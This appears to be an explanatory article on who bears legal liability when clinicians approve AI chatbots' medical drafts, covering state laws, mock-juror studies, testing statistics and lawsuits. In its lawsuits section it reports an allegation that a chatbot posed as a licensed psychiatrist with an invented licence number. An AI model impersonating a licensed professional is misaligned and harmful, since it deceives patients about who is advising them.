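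The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have someone read the messages, but it sets no standard for how carefully. It also accepts any licensed health care provider, so as worded, a physiotherapist could review a message about chemotherapy without being qualified in that task. Lawyers writing on LexBlog advise health care organisations to strengthen their processes so that the clinician's review doesn't become "a rubber stamp of approval".

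The Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment, to review "all records created with artificial intelligence" to the standards of the Texas Medical Board and to tell patients that AI is being used. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and a practitioner can lose their licence after three violations. A harmed patient would still have to sue for compensation.

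The duty to review covers only records. If a physician reads a chatbot's diagnosis on the screen and then writes the note without AI, the patient's file contains no record created by AI. The physician still has to tell the patient, but the duty to review may not apply to the chatbot's advice, even though it shaped the diagnosis.

If a chatbot suggests a diagnosis and drafts a message explaining it, and a physician carefully checks both, AB 3030 lets a Californian clinic send the message without mentioning AI, because the law's AI label is mainly meant to warn patients that no clinician has checked the message. In Texas, the physician must disclose the use of AI however thorough the check was. A second Texas law, H.B. 149, requires disclosure when AI is used in a health care service or treatment, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

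Patients have some reason to want to know that a chatbot was used, even after a clinician has checked its output. They might ask for a second opinion, or notice that the chatbot's summary omits an allergy. But people would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every document, and physicians don't disclose which textbook they consulted. Disclosure seems most useful when the tool records the patient's words or contributes substantially to a decision the patient has to make.

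Few states have gone as far as Texas for physicians. Manatt Health counts 46 bills on AI in health care settings in 2026. Seven had become law by the middle of the year, most of them about therapy. Colorado and Maine now forbid therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review. Some of the laws also go beyond disclosure and require consent, which gives patients the power to refuse.

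### What the hospital has to provide

A clinician can check individual answers, but only the hospital can choose the tool, test it on local patients and decide how much time staff have for each check. A published accuracy figure is not enough to choose a tool, because results depend on the prompt, the patients and how common the errors are.

Local testing needs more cases than hospitals may expect. If a chatbot makes no severe errors in *n* test cases, its true rate of severe errors could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a severe error, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 such cases, and someone has to judge each of them. A small test can rule out a terrible tool but can't show that a good one is safe, so the hospital has to keep monitoring the chatbot after launch.

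The hospital should monitor the reviewers as well as the model. It could add known errors to practice drafts and count how many staff correct. If they caught 60 of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish effective review from a formality. Training should use errors the chosen tool makes, since a general course on AI did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted mistakes.

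Giving clinicians enough time to check a chatbot's drafts is the easiest duty to neglect, because hospitals often buy these tools to save time. If a careful reading of a CT scan takes ten minutes, a radiologist can do 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break. A hospital that schedules 80 has in effect decided that nobody will check some of the drafts properly, even if its policy requires human review.

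Clinicians also need an easy way to report errors. A physician who sees the chatbot recommend a withdrawn drug may dismiss it as a fluke, but a hospital that collects such reports can notice the pattern, switch off the function and warn the developer.

### What the developer has to disclose

Developers know things that hospitals can't easily find out, such as which patients were missing from the test data and when the model changed. An update can make a hospital's local tests worthless because a different model may give different advice, as happened with opioid doses in the experiments by Young and Matthews. Hospitals therefore need notice before an update and, ideally, the option to keep the old version until they have tested the new one. When one hospital reports an error, the developer should also tell all the others using the same model.

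On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that protect clinicians' right to use their own judgement when AI tools inform patient care and place requirements on the tools' developers (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). But he vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with what happens when a clinician overrides such a tool or fails to (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). The bill would also have entitled clinicians to a written explanation of the decision support tools their employers give them (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

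### A missed tumour

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The standard is what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, so an error is not automatically negligent. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive.

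Suppose a model drafts a chest CT report that describes the lungs as clear, and a radiologist signs it. The scan shows a small tumour, which another hospital finds a year later, after it has spread. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, and breached it if a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. The model's omission is a poor excuse, because the radiologist vouched for the reading by signing it. If the software's log shows that the radiologist signed after 20 seconds and never scrolled through the upper lungs, the patient has a strong case. If the radiologist looked at every slice and the tumour was hidden behind a blood vessel, careful colleagues might have missed it too.

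The patient also has to show that the delay made a difference. If the tumour had already spread by the time of the first scan, an earlier diagnosis might not have changed the outcome. The hospital could share liability if it allowed too little time for reading scans, and the developer could if it knew the model often missed such tumours and did not disclose this.

Now suppose the model flagged the tumour, and the radiologist looked at it, took it for a blood vessel and deleted the finding. The patient suffers the same harm, and this radiologist was more careful than the one who signed after 20 seconds. But the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the computer found the cancer and the doctor ignored it. The lawyer may also have evidence of the flag, because some hospitals permanently store the AI's marks with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 paper on stress in the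 profession.

A radiologist who overrules the model and misses a tumour may still have acted reasonably. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and the model flags 9 of them along with 50 healthy scans. If the radiologist dismisses all 50 false alarms and one real tumour, 50 of the 51 dismissals are correct, but a court will hear only about the missed tumour.

### What mock jurors decided

In an experiment described in *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how much such a flag matters. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one against a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rates.

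In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had missed the bleed along with the radiologist, a difference that could be due to chance, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told the error rate assume AI gets everything right.

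A March 2026 follow-up tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected judgments of liability, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

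A second reading brought the blame back to roughly the level in the earlier story without AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but lowers the legal risk. Reading twice may help the patient less than it helps the practice, since physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better when they judged the case before seeing the model's analysis. A hospital could pay for a routine that looks careful to a jury but catches no more errors.

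The effects may differ in size in court, because these participants read a short text online, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together. But radiologists can reasonably fear the pattern, and that fear could change how they work. Grayson Baird, who worked on the follow-up study, argues that the risk of wrongly overruling the AI discourages radiologists from disagreeing with it, which leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients. In the tumour example, a radiologist who never overruled the model would send 50 healthy people for follow-up to avoid one wrong dismissal. That may be worthwhile if the cancer is deadly and the follow-up is a harmless scan, but not if the follow-up is a lung biopsy.

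### Following and rejecting advice on treatment

Legal scholars predicted that fear of lawsuits would stop physicians from following AI when it recommended something unusual. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether that fear was warranted in an experiment with 2,000 US adults, which Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a physician gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose the physician gave or the other one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

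The table arranges the average ratings from the newer study by the dose that the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

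For the same dose, the physician always got a higher rating when the AI had agreed, though two of the six differences could be due to chance. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points with either dose, and keeping to the standard dose raised it by 0.29. German physicians rated a nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it, which is especially interesting because German courts rely on medical experts.

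When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice similarly. Physicians who fear liability therefore have little reason to refuse unusual advice, but they do have a reason not to reject conventional advice. The effects are modest, and every average rating was above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and using chatbots since then may have changed how much people trust them.

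### Lawsuits so far

No court appears to have ruled on a malpractice claim in which a clinician approved a chatbot's mistake. Most malpractice cases end in private settlements, and those that go to trial take years, so such disputes may already exist out of public view.

The known lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice involve no clinician between the chatbot and the user. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect users who ask about their health. Manatt Health reports that Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist with an invented licence number. The state is suing under its medical practice law, so it doesn't have to prove that a patient was harmed.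 These cases could settle whether a developer can be liable for advice its chatbot gives directly to users, but not how to divide liability when a physician has approved the advice.

A case that didn't involve AI comes closer to careless supervision. The Radiology Group, a company in Atlanta, paid $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit over scans interpreted by unlicensed workers in India. According to the *AI misdiagnosis case tracker* on AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, evidence showed radiologists approving the results in as little as 30 seconds. A settlement sets no precedent, but a lawyer could make much the same argument about a radiologist who signs a model's drafts that quickly.

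### Whether supervision puts the blame in the wrong place

Critics of supervised use argue that it makes clinicians take the blame for systems they can't adequately check. National Nurses United (2026), a US nurses' union, argued in support of AB 2575 that employers increasingly require staff to use tools whose recommendations they "cannot independently evaluate or easily override", and that developers and hospitals can then shift responsibility to the worker who was supposed to catch the error.

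The evidence on human checking supports much of this. In the CORA study, for example, physicians reached the right answer in only a third of the decisions where the chatbot was wrong. Blaming one of them for a missed error would be unfair. It may also be legally wrong, since a physician who misses what most careful colleagues would miss has probably not been negligent. The patient could then be left with a physician who isn't liable, because the error was hard to spot, and a developer who blames the physician for approving it.

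Defenders of the signature reply that someone needs a personal reason to check the report, because if nobody's name is on it, everyone can assume that somebody else checked it. As this argument predicts, the physicians in the study by Zhang and colleagues checked every statement in the drafts because they were responsible for all of it. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers opposed AB 2575 in a letter published by the California Hospital Association. The coalition argued that clinicians already keep full oversight and responsibility, and that the bill would let health care workers override a tool without review, which could harm patients. The concern about overrides is legitimate, because overriding a correct output is also an error.

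The reply works for errors that a diligent reader can find. A radiologist who might have to defend the report in court has good reason to look carefully for a fracture. But the threat of a lawsuit won't help a primary care physician notice a missing test that only a kidney specialist would think of. It can even make the check worse if, as the mock jurors' answers suggest, the safest course is to agree with the machine. Personal liability is therefore easiest to justify where the clinician has the skill, source material and time to check the output, and the hospital controls at least the last two.

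### Ways to share liability

AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's fault and the harm, and so ends their liability. Developers and hospitals could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

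Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 50% at fault, the hospital 30% and the physician 20%. If each pays in proportion, the developer owes $500,000. If the physician's failure to override the tool counts as a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing. Courts generally accept this defence only when the later event was hard to foresee, and developers can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee automation bias. The veto therefore doesn't mean that the defence will succeed, but patients may have to contest it case by case.

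A draft federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further, requiring developers to take reasonable care and to share liability for foreseeable harms with the organisations that use their tools. A failed Louisiana bill would have made chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had been careful. Such a rule would spare patients from having to prove what went wrong inside a model, which *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, describes as one of the main legal difficulties. But it could also lead companies to withdraw medical features that help more people than they harm. Missouri instead considered a bill that would have explicitly extended malpractice to clinicians who rely too heavily on AI. Manatt Health found that states passed no new laws on liability for AI's harms in the first half of 2026, but some older laws address it. California, for example,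 already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to LegiScan.

Radiologists are also divided over who should be liable for an AI system's bad outcomes. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. Before legislators settle the question, hospitals can negotiate contracts that require the developer to cover part of the cost of the model's errors and give notice of every update, though a small clinic whose staff use a free chatbot has little power to demand either.
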